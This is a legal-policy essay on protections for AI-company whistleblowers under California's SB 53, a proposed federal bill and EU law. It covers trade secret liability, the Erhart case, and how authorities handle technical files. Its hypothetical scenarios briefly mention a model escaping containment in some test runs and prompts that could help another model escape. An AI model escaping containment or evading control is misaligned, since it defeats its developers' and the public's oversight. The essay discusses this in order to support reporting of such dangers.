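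Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned its clients in June 2025 that they could face complaints about biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards "or other subjective concerns". It suggested that industry groups comment on the bill's scope, because the bill could cover every employer that uses AI tools. The concern about scope is fair. The bill excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, but its definition of artificial intelligence also includes a "set of techniques", to which that exclusion does not clearly apply. The worry about subjective concerns is weaker, because an employee who merely dislikes a safeguard has no breach of federal law or substantial and specific danger to report.

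The firm expected employers to revise their non-disclosure agreements but did not list the loss of trade secrets among the risks. AI companies have objected to whistleblower laws in general because of that risk, and the word "lawful" in this bill partly addresses their objection.

### Where the bill stands

Neither version of the bill appears to have left committee. The Senate version went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the House version to the Committee on Education and Workforce. Policy Soup, a bill-tracking site, lists the Senate bill as still in committee, with no committee activity. In September, Grassley tried to bypass the committee by passing the Senate bill by unanimous consent, but he did not succeed. The deadline for passage is 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends.

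The remaining route this year is the amendment to the annual defense bill that Grassley and Coons offered in June, but as of early December there appears to be no public sign that negotiators have accepted it.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, the lead House sponsor of the whistleblower bill, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which includes a narrower version of the protection. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, section 113 protects employees and contractors who are "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law", with the same double back pay. The summary mentions neither security vulnerabilities nor dangers that break no law. Under that description, the engineer would be protected for reporting the leak only if it violated federal AI law, and "lawfully" would raise the same doubt about her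 attachments.

For three years, the draft would also displace state laws that specifically target AI model development. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as raising the leading state protections against retaliation to a national standard. That does not match the summary of section 113, because SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger even where no rule has been broken. If the draft displaced SB 53's whistleblower section, those employees would lose that protection. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) had already urged Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as a federal minimum, in addition to state protections and never in exchange for them.

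ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported in June that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee. Trahan was still reworking the provisions on frontier models in late November, and it is unclear whether section 113 will survive in its original form.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate. The whistleblower bill has sponsors from both parties, who could reintroduce it quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for laws on the safety of frontier models, but considers the timing uncertain while a Republican president can veto them. In a new bill, the sponsors could adopt the July amendments and also define "lawful", which those amendments do not define.

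## Whether an employee can still be sued over trade secrets under the two US texts

Since 2016, federal law has given immunity from trade secret claims to people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains its own immunity. The federal immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, although both texts protect employees who make such reports. The engineer could attach her test method to such a report, keep her job under SB 53 and still be sued over trade secrets.

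The company could easily sue her. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2022), a person misappropriates a trade secret if she discloses it without the owner's consent, knowing that she had a duty to keep it secret. Emailing the test method to the Attorney General fits that description unless an exception applies. The company could claim its actual loss or a reasonable royalty, plus up to twice that amount if she acted wilfully and maliciously. It could also seek an injunction to stop her sending more files. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of property, such as her laptop, before she knows about the case.

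If the official keeps the file confidential, the company has probably lost little, so the damages should be small, but defending the case would still be expensive. Prosecution is much less likely, because the main criminal offence requires intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and an engineer who writes to a regulator is not selling it.

### What the immunity covers

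Congress created the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, using wording from an amendment by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley. Grassley now sponsors the AI whistleblower bill, and he may have thought it did not need its own immunity.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an employee is not civilly or criminally liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret if she does so "in confidence" and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She must disclose it either to an attorney or, directly or through someone else, to a federal, state, or local government official.

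These conditions are generous in some respects. The engineer needs only to suspect a violation of any law. Unlike in the EU, she does not have to show that the official needed each file. Before 2016, federal trade secret law exempted only reports to a government body with authority over the violation. Congress dropped that requirement, so she would not lose the immunity by picking the wrong agency.

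The word "solely" narrows the protection. The company could argue that the employee really wanted to embarrass it or help a rival. A court might reply that dislike of her employer is a motive, while the purpose of the disclosure was still to report a violation. This argument doesn't arise in the EU, where the reporter's motives don't matter.

The immunity also applies only to trade secret law, so it does not stop the company from suing her for breaking her non-disclosure agreement, infringing its copyright or misusing its computers. For covered employees, SB 53 addresses suits over the agreement by barring developers from enforcing a contract that prevents a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill would have the same effect. But the bill only prevents contracts from waiving the rights and remedies it creates, so the employee would have to persuade a court that those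 rights include protection from being sued under her agreement.

Any contract that governs trade secrets or confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to the employer's policy document on reporting suspected violations. An employer that omits this can still sue for ordinary damages, but it cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from an employee who never got the notice.

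### Officials, managers, lawyers and the press

The immunity and the two whistleblower texts list different recipients. The table assumes that the engineer suspects a violation of law and, for the bill, that a court considers her act lawful.

| Who receives the test method | Immunity from trade secret claims | SB 53's whistleblower section | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Probably |
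| A member of Congress | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Her own lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Her supervisor | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| The EU's AI Office | No | No | Unclear |
| A newspaper | No | No | No |

The omission of supervisors from the list of recipients should rarely matter. A trade secret claim requires disclosure without express or implied consent, and a company can hardly claim that it didn't consent to staff sharing its secrets with its managers. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, so suing someone for using it would be strange. Telling a colleague who isn't cleared to see the test results is riskier.

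Congress did not define "government official", but a senator is one in the ordinary sense. The engineer would still have to disclose the test method in confidence, so she could give it to a senator's office but not read it out at a public hearing. The AI Office is a European body, so an engineer in San Francisco who sends it a trade secret cannot rely on this immunity.

SB 53 gives the engineer no protected way to ask an outsider which files to send. The federal immunity does let her show the files to a lawyer for that purpose, though the lawyer may not understand them.

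If she later goes to court, she can include the secret in a document filed under seal. This part of the immunity does not require a suspected violation, so it would help even an engineer who had reported a danger that broke no law.

### Dangers that break no law

In one version of the engineer's case, the company has broken no rule. It has not released the model or made a false statement, and its published safety framework does not promise to stop testing after an escape. The engineer reasonably believes the model could still cause a catastrophe, and she sends the Attorney General the test method. SB 53 probably prohibits the company from dismissing her for this. The federal immunity does not apply, because she suspects no violation of law.

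In practice, many employees could cite some possible violation. For example, if a framework commits the company to "adequate" containment, an engineer has a plausible reason to suspect a breach, and she keeps the immunity even if she is wrong. But SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework, so staff at smaller ones have less to cite. The rule also puts candid employees at a disadvantage. An engineer who writes that the company has broken no law but that its testing is dangerous loses the immunity that a colleague with a vague suspicion of a violation would have.

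Under the federal bill, the employee could try to argue that she was reporting a violation of law, because the bill classifies a failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger as an "AI violation". The company would have a good answer, because the bill only protects people who report dangers and doesn't require anyone to respond to them.

If the company won that point, she could lose more under the bill than under SB 53, because the bill protects only a "lawful act". When she suspects a violation, the immunity is a strong reason to call her disclosure lawful, since federal trade secret law expressly does not prohibit it. But when she reports a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was a misappropriation and therefore unlawful. She might then have no defence to the lawsuit and no protection against dismissal.

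### The auditor who copied the bank's files

The most useful California case on copying documents is *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc*, decided by the Southern District of California in 2017. Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, believed that the bank was breaking the law and withholding information from its regulators. According to the decision, he emailed confidential files to his private account, downloaded others to his own computer and a USB drive, and gave documents to the bank's principal regulator. He also sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers, for safekeeping, and opened some files on his girlfriend's computer.

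The bank dismissed him in June 2015, and he sued for retaliation that October. *The New York Times* reported the lawsuit the next day, and the share price of the bank's parent company fell 30%. A few days later the bank sued him. Its claims included breach of his confidentiality agreement, disloyalty, fraud and computer misuse, but it brought none under a trade secret statute, so the 2016 immunity would not have given him a direct defence even if it had existed when he copied the files.

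The bank asked Judge Cynthia Bashant to reject thirteen defences based on whistleblower law. She rejected six, four because they relied on laws with no whistleblower protection and two because they were duplicates, and let the other seven proceed. She weighed the interest in enforcing the confidentiality agreement against the public interest in whistleblowing. Courthouse News quotes her view that if the law lets an employee give the government information, "including documents", the employer cannot seek to hold the employee liable in tort for doing so.

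The judge did not approve everything Erhart took. According to Proskauer (2017), a law firm that represents employers, he had to show that he took only the documents necessary to support his whistleblower claims. Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures* reports that she let his defence proceed for the copies that went to his mother and girlfriend, but not for the alleged leaks to *The New York Times*.

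The Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023) describes a three-week trial in 2022 in which a jury rejected all six of the bank's remaining claims and awarded Erhart $1.5 million for retaliation and defamation. An appeal court upheld the award in February 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's case that October, ten years after Erhart sued, according to Law360's *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart* (2025).

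Another judge could decide a similar case differently. The 2017 order does not bind other courts, and the appeal did not concern the bank's claims over the documents. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), according to JD Supra, a federal court applying California law held that a whistleblower may not "pilfer" proprietary documents just because they might help expose a violation. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a judgment against an employee who had copied about eleven gigabytes of company files. The court did not adopt a whistleblower exception to confidentiality agreements.

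Erhart also had to defend a separate lawsuit by the bank's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, because some of the files held Garrabrants's personal information. According to Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024), a jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502, and the trial court added more than $1.3 million in attorney's fees. The California Court of Appeal (2023) reversed the judgment and sent the case back, partly because jurors had been wrongly told that Erhart needed to believe the documents might have been lost or destroyed if he had not removed them. The 2016 immunity would not have helped him either, because the claims concerned privacy and computer access. An engineer facing the same choice should remove personal details that have nothing to do with her report.

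### Does copying make the act unlawful?

Erhart's jury found that the bank had violated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which, like the AI bill, protects a "lawful act." He kept protection for his reports despite his extensive copying. The verdict is encouraging for employees, but it is not a ruling on what "lawful" means.

How the engineer gets the files probably matters most. If she copies the manager's memo and the test logs from folders she uses every day, she has a good argument under the 2017 order, because each document supports her report. If she copies the whole code repository to sort through at home, her case looks more like *Cafasso*. The federal immunity covers disclosing a secret but expressly does not authorise "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". If she used a colleague's password to get the test results, the company could pursue her for that even though she sent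 them only to the Attorney General. The EU's immunity usually also covers how the reporter got the information.

Keeping the copies creates another risk. Erhart had agreed to return all confidential material when he left, and the bank also accused him of deleting hundreds of files from his work laptop. An engineer does not need to delete anything from her laptop, and once an official has the documents, it is harder to justify keeping a second set in her flat.

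Judge Bashant's reasoning may also help an employee who reports a lawful danger. SB 53 permits a covered employee to give the Attorney General information about a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law, so a California court could conclude that the company may not sue her for doing so. The company would cite SB 53's clause preserving existing rights and remedies. More importantly, a state statute cannot cancel a federal claim, so the company could sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act instead.

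### When the lawsuit is the retaliation

The company's lawsuit might itself break the ban on retaliation. Under SB 53, this is easiest to argue if the company sues for breach of a non-disclosure agreement, because section 1107.1, in FindLaw's text, forbids a developer to "enforce" a contract that prevents a protected disclosure. If the company sues over trade secrets instead, the engineer would have to show that it "retaliates" against her by suing. SB 53 does not define that word or limit it to decisions about her job, so she could argue that it covers a lawsuit.

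The link between the employee's disclosure and the company's action would be unusually easy to prove, because a company that sues her for sending the test method to the Attorney General states the disclosure as its reason. After a dismissal, the company can give another reason, such as poor performance.

Companies' constitutional right to go to court is a harder issue. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal labour board could not halt an employer's lawsuit that had a reasonable basis, even if the employer had sued in revenge. Judges might apply the same idea to whistleblower law and treat only baseless lawsuits as retaliation. A trade secret claim is close to baseless against someone who clearly has the federal immunity, but not against someone who reported a danger that broke no law. The retaliation argument would therefore be weakest for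 this second group, who need it most.

BofI also sued Erhart's mother and his former girlfriend. In *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the trial judge had rightly let the jury hear about these lawsuits, because they could show the bank's hostility towards him. The lawsuits helped to prove that his dismissal was retaliatory, but the court held that the jury could not compensate him for the distress they caused.

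The federal bill's wording is less helpful to employees than SB 53's. It prohibits employers from directly or indirectly threatening or harassing a covered individual, but then refers to the "terms and conditions of employment or post-employment". An employer could argue that a trade secret lawsuit doesn't change those terms. A former employee whose company sued her and froze her equity would have a better case, because the equity is probably one of her post-employment terms.

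Gitau and colleagues' proposed ban on impeding reports would make the argument easier, because it is broad enough that suing a whistleblower under trade secret law could count as impeding her. Until Congress adopts something like it, her one remedy in trade secret law itself is that the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees if it brought its claim in bad faith and lost.

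### The worry about bulk copying

Employers object that a broad immunity would let staff take whatever they liked and call it whistleblowing afterwards. White and Williams, a law firm, criticised the 2017 order for in effect approving the taking of company data, including consumers' personal information. The worry is reasonable even when the employee is honest. The social security numbers of BofI's customers were in the email account of Erhart's mother, and they stayed private because she chose not to share them. A copy of a frontier model's weights in a private account would be a much more serious problem, whatever the person's intentions.

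The existing immunity covers reports of a suspected violation of any kind of law, but it is otherwise narrow. It protects confidential disclosure to an official or a lawyer, so it would not cover someone who also passed the files to a competitor or a friend. It does not protect breaking into a system. The 2017 order adds a necessity test where an employee relies on public policy to excuse breaking a confidentiality agreement. Congress could extend the immunity to serious dangers and keep all of these limits, in which case an employee who copied the whole repository would be no better off than now.

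Employers could reasonably object that whether something is dangerous is more a matter of opinion than whether it breaks the law, so more people would claim the wider immunity. This objection is weak for SB 53, which sets a very high threshold of harm. It is stronger against the federal bill, which sets no such threshold, and Congress might want a necessity condition there in return for the wider immunity. California could remove claims under its own trade secret law, but only Congress can limit claims under the federal one.

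## What officials may do with the technical material they receive

The federal immunity protects the engineer only if she discloses her test method in confidence, but it does not require the official who receives the method to keep it confidential. Any such duty has to come from other law. A stricter duty weakens the company's case for keeping the method out of her report.

| Recipient | Limit on the recipient | Who else may lawfully see the material |
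|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Must consider trade secret risks before passing a report on | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies |
| National authority in the EU | May use or disclose trade secrets only for proper follow-up | Whoever the follow-up requires, such as experts or prosecutors |
| The EU's AI Office | Article 78 of the AI Act and professional secrecy | Appointed experts and, late in a case, the company's outside lawyers |
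| U.S. federal agency | Disclosure without legal authority is a crime | Other officials where the law allows, and Congress |
| Member of Congress | Rules of the House or Senate | No general statutory limit |

### California: closed to the public, open to other agencies

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request a state agency's documents. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from that Act, so a rival developer cannot obtain the engineer's test method by filing a request. According to the text on AGORA, the legislature justified the exemption by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It didn't mention trade secrets there, though the exemption protects them too.

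Under California's general rule, an exemption lets an agency refuse a request for a document but does not forbid the agency to release it. SB 53's exemption covers employee reports only if they are made under its own whistleblower section. If the colleague who prepares training data sent the same test method under the general whistleblower statute, the Attorney General would need another exemption to withhold it, such as the one for investigative files.

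The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may each pass the engineer's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They need not remove the trade secrets, warn the company or make the recipient promise secrecy, so an official who weighed the risks could forward the full report and still comply.

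A careful official might send the prompts to a federal cybersecurity agency, whose specialists could repeat the test, and tell the Legislature only that a model had escaped in 3 of 40 runs. SB 53 leaves that choice to the officials. Copies sent outside the state agencies also come under different records laws. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers those held by a federal agency, and the Legislature has an open records statute with its own exemptions.

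Under SB 53, when a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the summary from unauthorised access. The law has no equally strict rule for employees' reports, although an employee may attach raw test logs, which are more sensitive than a summary the company wrote itself.

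The Attorney General's annual summary of covered employees' reports, due from 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The office must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security. The first summaries may contain very little, because even a one-line description might identify the company if only two employees submit reports in a year and only a handful of developers are large enough for SB 53 to cover.

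SB 53 is weakest on how files reach the Attorney General. Covered employees may use the office's whistleblower hotline, and section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires the office to keep what callers disclose confidential during its initial review. Callers can describe a concern or a test score by phone, but they can't send a folder of logs, and SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to set up a secure way to receive documents. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) predicted that the Attorney General would introduce a whistleblower channel in line with SB 53. It is unclear whether the office has since published a procedure for receiving technical files, so the engineer should call and ask before she emails any.

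### The EU: use limited to follow-up

Under Article 16(4) of the European Union's whistleblower directive, national authorities may not use or disclose trade secrets from a report beyond "what is necessary for proper follow-up". Follow-up means checking whether the allegations are accurate and dealing with the breach, for example through an investigation or a prosecution. An authority could therefore ask an outside specialist to repeat the engineer's test, or pass her evidence to a prosecutor, but it could not give her test method to a ministry that wants to help a domestic AI company. SB 53 regulates only the sharing of reports and does not limit what the Attorney General's own staff do with them.

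Judges deciding whether an authority's follow-up was "proper" might reason as Germany's Federal Supreme Court did in a 2024 ruling on the disclosure of trade secrets in competition investigations. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the court required a disclosure to be suitable, necessary and appropriate, and weighed the investigators' needs against the constitutional protection of commercial confidentiality.

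The Directive also requires authorities to run channels that keep unauthorised staff out, to train the people who handle reports, and to store reports no longer than necessary. An authority that cannot deal with a report must forward it securely to one that can, and tell the reporter. The Directive requires member states to penalise people who reveal a reporter's identity, but does not require penalties for officials who reveal a company's trade secrets. A company whose secrets were leaked would have to rely on national law.

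Article 16(4) covers only national authorities. The engineer would probably report a breach of Article 55 to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and whose main duty of confidentiality comes from Article 78 of the AI Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 167 Trustful cooperation of competent authorities* gives the reasoning behind that duty, which is that everyone involved in applying the Act should respect the confidentiality of what they learn and protect intellectual property and trade secrets, among other things. The EU's founding treaties separately bind Commission officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave.

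The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets the rules for formal cases. If the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must first assess their security protocols, and they must keep sensitive information confidential in accordance with Article 78. Once the Commission opens proceedings against a provider, it may not disclose business secrets from the case unless an exception applies, such as an overriding interest in disclosure. Whoever claims a document is confidential then has a week to object.

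The provider also has a right to defend itself, so after the Commission notifies it of preliminary findings, it receives every document mentioned in those findings, with confidential parts redacted. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the whole file without redactions, on condition that they share nothing with their client.

### When the file identifies the reporter

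The company already knows its own secrets, so the greater danger at this stage is that it works out who sent the documents. This happened to Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, who gave the Commission documents about the company's anti-competitive contracts in 1973. The Commission later handed over copies that helped the company identify him. Swiss police arrested him, and a court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for only half of his losses, partly because he had not warned officials that the documents could give him away.

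The current rules reduce this risk but do not remove it. AIWI reports that the AI Office needs a whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. But under the July regulation, people who voluntarily supply their own documents agree that the provider's side may get access to them. The regulation doesn't explain how this applies to an employee who sends her employer's memo. In exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers, if disclosure would harm the person who submitted it too much. The engineer should therefore state in her report that only three people have seen the results of 4 May, which is the kind of warning Adams failed to give.

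### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people can report in any EU language and use a secure inbox to attach documents and answer follow-up questions, all without giving their names. This makes it easier for an engineer to report in stages.

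The Commission says the tool uses certified encryption and accepts information "in any relevant format", according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). That should cover memos, spreadsheets and logs, but it is less clear whether it covers a large code repository. Files that contain working attack code, possibly including the prompts and outputs of a hacking test, could also cause problems. In formal proceedings, the Commission treats a document containing malware as not received. Those rules can hardly apply to an anonymous inbox, since they also require an electronic signature, but the engineer would be wise to describe such a file before uploading it.

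According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or exceptionally six, as national authorities do. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but only if it has made at least a preliminary finding of an infringement. A concern without evidence would rarely support such a finding, so in an urgent case the engineer has a reason to send the score and the memo at the start.

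Three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI. The non-profit advised on the drafting of the tool's policies and finds the framework promising, but says it "cannot verify these protections in practice." Its survey of employees at frontier AI companies shows why a dedicated channel matters, with one respondent wanting a place where sharing information was clearly "both authorized and appropriate".

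Users have to pick the right form. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide by Latvia's central bank, explains that a separate complaints tool is open to anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, but is not anonymous. The whistleblower tool runs outside the Commission's web domain, so its security depends partly on whoever hosts it.

### Federal agencies and members of Congress

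The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not restrict what recipients may do with the material. For federal agencies, general law supplies most of the limits. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work unless the law authorises it. Violators lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Prosecutions are rare, though, and the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the statute. They can still ask a court to stop an agency from releasing a document unlawfully.

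The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public. The Trade Secrets Act usually requires them to, which makes the federal position stricter than California's. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must also generally notify whoever submitted confidential commercial information before releasing it, so the submitter can object. But when the engineer sends in the test method, she is the submitter, so the agency might have no duty to notify the company.

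Members of Congress have far more freedom. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so nobody can use it to get the engineer's files from a senator, but the Trade Secrets Act probably doesn't stop the senator from releasing them. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over their legislative acts. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and placed the rest in the record. The Supreme Court held the following year that he could not be questioned in court about the hearing, but that the clause did not protect his arrangement to have a private publisher print the papers. A senator who read out the engineer's prompts at a hearing would have the same protection.

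Under Senate rules, senators who disclose the Senate's confidential business can be expelled, and staff can be dismissed. It is unclear whether a whistleblower's email counts as confidential business, and senators would decide that themselves. The engineer would do better to approach a committee that agrees in advance to receive the files in confidence. Sending them to an agency wouldn't entirely keep them from Congress, because the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

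### Whether secure recipients justify wider disclosure

Supporters of wider disclosure can argue that a trade secret loses its value when rivals learn it, and a regulator who keeps it confidential is not a rival. Governments already accept this. When the Commission evaluates a model, the July regulation lets it demand source code, model weights and the same levels of access as the provider's own staff. A company can hardly claim that officials who may hold this material cannot be trusted with a test log. Saunders's independent organisation, which would receive trade secrets under a duty of confidentiality, is based on the same argument.

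The comparison is imperfect because, when the Commission demands access, it specifies the technical means in advance and may inspect a model on the provider's own systems without taking a copy. An employee's report creates a new copy, which may pass through her laptop, her personal email account and an official's inbox. So an authority may be able to examine a company's secrets safely but have no safe way to receive them from an employee.

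Officials also sometimes fail to protect information they have a duty to keep confidential. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in which hackers reached confidential documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online, and the agency said the hackers had altered some of them beforehand. In June 2022 the California Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, accidentally published personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons. Neither leak required an official to break a promise of secrecy, so stricter secrecy rules alone would not have prevented them. The leaks lend support to the trade groups that asked California for "ironclad safeguards."

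The strength of their point depends on the file. Rivals would gain little if the score of 4 May leaked from the Attorney General's office. The prompts are more dangerous because someone could use them to help another model escape, which would harm the public as well as the company. The weights are worth stealing in themselves, and a regulator's inbox is not a suitable place for them.

For material other than model weights, the security risk is a better reason to provide secure channels than to create a trade secret exception. Punishing the engineer would not make the Attorney General's servers safer, and the engineer cannot fix them. California could reduce the risk at little cost by extending the need-to-know rule to covered employees' reports and giving the Attorney General a secure inbox like the AI Office's. Congress has more to do, because the federal bill would protect reports to any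 of its 535 voting members, each with a separate office and staff.

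## One report, from bare concern to source code, under each set of rules

The following case is invented. An analyst on the safety team of a large California developer tests new models for a dangerous capability. The company's published framework promises that it will not release any model that scores above 20 on her test. On 9 September a new model scores 31, and on 1 October the company releases it anyway, in the EU as well as the United States. What the capability is doesn't matter here. Her report could contain:

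1. The concern: the company released a model that its own framework says it should have held back.
2. The score: 31 on 9 September, against a limit of 20.
3. The memo in which a director notes the score and approves the release.
4. The test method, with the prompts and the model's outputs.
5. The source code of the software that runs and marks the test.

She has no reason to send the model weights. The model is on sale, so an official with the test method could run the test on the public version, although safeguards added since September might change the score.

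Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must comply with its own published framework, so the company's promise is also a legal duty. Each failure can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty, so that office is the obvious place to send the report. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. If the summary gives a score below 31, there may be a second violation, but if it gives the true score, the analyst can repeat it without disclosing anything confidential.

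The EU's AI Act does not enforce company frameworks as such, so under it she would report that the company failed to mitigate a risk it had measured, in breach of Article 55. The federal bill covers violations of federal law but not of California law, so under that bill she would have to report a substantial and specific danger that the company had not responded to appropriately.

The wording of the bare concern therefore affects which rules cover it. "The company broke its framework" would be enough for SB 53 but probably not for the bill. If she adds that managers released a model they knew to be dangerous, the report also qualifies under the bill and Article 55, and it still discloses no technical detail.

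### What each text protects

In the table, "protected" means the company may not punish her for the report. Whether it could sue her over trade secrets is a separate question under the two American texts. The table assumes that each text applies to her, that Congress has passed the federal bill, and that the company has adopted the Right to Warn principles. In the public rows, she has already reported to the company and to an authority, and neither took appropriate action within the EU's time limits.

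No court appears to have applied any of these rules to a report from an AI company, so every cell in the table is a prediction. An asterisk marks cells that depend on wording whose meaning is unsettled, and "protected*" means probably protected.

| Text and recipient | Concern | Score | Memo | Test method | Source code | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter: board or regulator | Protected | Protected* | Protected* | Protected* | Arguable* | Principle 2, and no "unnecessary" release |
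| Letter: public | Protected | Protected | Protected* | Arguable* | Not protected | Principle 4, "after other processes have failed" |
| SB 53: internal | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Arguable* | Section 1107.1(a), "the information discloses" |
| SB 53: Attorney General | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected* | Arguable* | The same words, and silence on trade secrets |
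| SB 53: public | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Section 1107.1(a), list of recipients |
| Federal bill: internal | Protected* | Protected* | Protected* | Protected* | Protected* | Section 3(a), "regarding" |
| Federal bill: agency or Congress | Protected* | Protected* | Protected* | Protected* | Protected* | Section 3(a), "regarding" and "lawful act" |
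| Federal bill: public | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Section 3(a), list of recipients |
| EU: internal | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Arguable* | Article 6, conditions for protection |
| EU: authority or AI Office | Protected | Protected | Protected | Arguable* | Not protected* | Article 21(2), "necessary for revealing a breach" |
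| EU: public | Protected | Protected* | Arguable* | Not protected* | Not protected | Articles 15 and 21(2) |

If the analyst goes to an authority, all four texts at least probably protect her disclosure of the concern, the score and the memo. They begin to differ over the test method. SB 53 probably protects disclosing it, because the outputs show the dangerous capability and the section has no trade secret exception. The company has a stronger objection in the EU, because the breach is the release, and the score and the memo already reveal that without the method. The analyst could answer that the company is bound to call her test unreliable, and that nobody can settle whether it is without seeing the prompts.

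The federal bill gives her the most protection for disclosing the source code. The software that produced the score is plainly information regarding the release. It is less clear whether sending a trade secret is a "lawful act", but the existing federal immunity for confidential reports of suspected violations helps her. Oddly, her employer's breach of California law makes her disclosure lawful even though it doesn't count as a violation under the bill. SB 53 gives her less protection, because the software shows nothing wrong unless a court treats it and the score as one piece of information. In the EU, disclosing the code is unnecessary until somebody disputes how the software marked the test.

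Internal reports cause fewer problems, since a company can hardly complain that its own managers saw its secrets. In the European Union's whistleblower directive, necessity matters under Article 21, when a company sues the reporter or claims that she broke a restriction on disclosure. The general conditions for protection, in Article 6, do not mention it.

SB 53 has a smaller gap for internal reports. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could use the channel properly and have no claim under the section if the company identified and punished her. The analyst has a score and a memo, which should give her reasonable cause.

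The other gap could affect the analyst. California's general whistleblower statute, in FindLaw's text, protects disclosures "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", but SB 53's section omits those words. Reporting test results to her manager is the analyst's job, so the company might describe her email of 9 September as routine work. Because she is reporting a violation of law, she could rely on the general statute for that email as well.

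The two American texts don't protect any disclosure to the public, even of the bare concern. The letter and the EU rules protect some public disclosures but differ over the memo. The letter would probably let her publish it as a last resort. In the EU, the company could argue that the score alone was enough to tell the public about the breach, and she could reply that the memo shows the release was deliberate. Both arguments are reasonable, so the table marks that cell as arguable.

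### The deciding words side by side

One extra file shows how the four tests differ. Suppose the analyst also has the scores of the company's previous model, including a 12 on the same evaluation. The file doesn't itself show wrongdoing, but it helps an outsider see how unusual a score of 31 is.

| Deciding words | Text | What the test looks at | The older scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the information discloses" | SB 53 | What the file shows | Doubtful on their own |
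| "information regarding" | Federal bill | What the file is about | Covered, if sending them is lawful |
| "necessary for revealing a breach" | EU | What the recipient needs | Covered if an official could not judge the 31 without them |
| "after other processes have failed" | Letter, principle 4 | What happened before publication | Covered unless their release is unnecessary |

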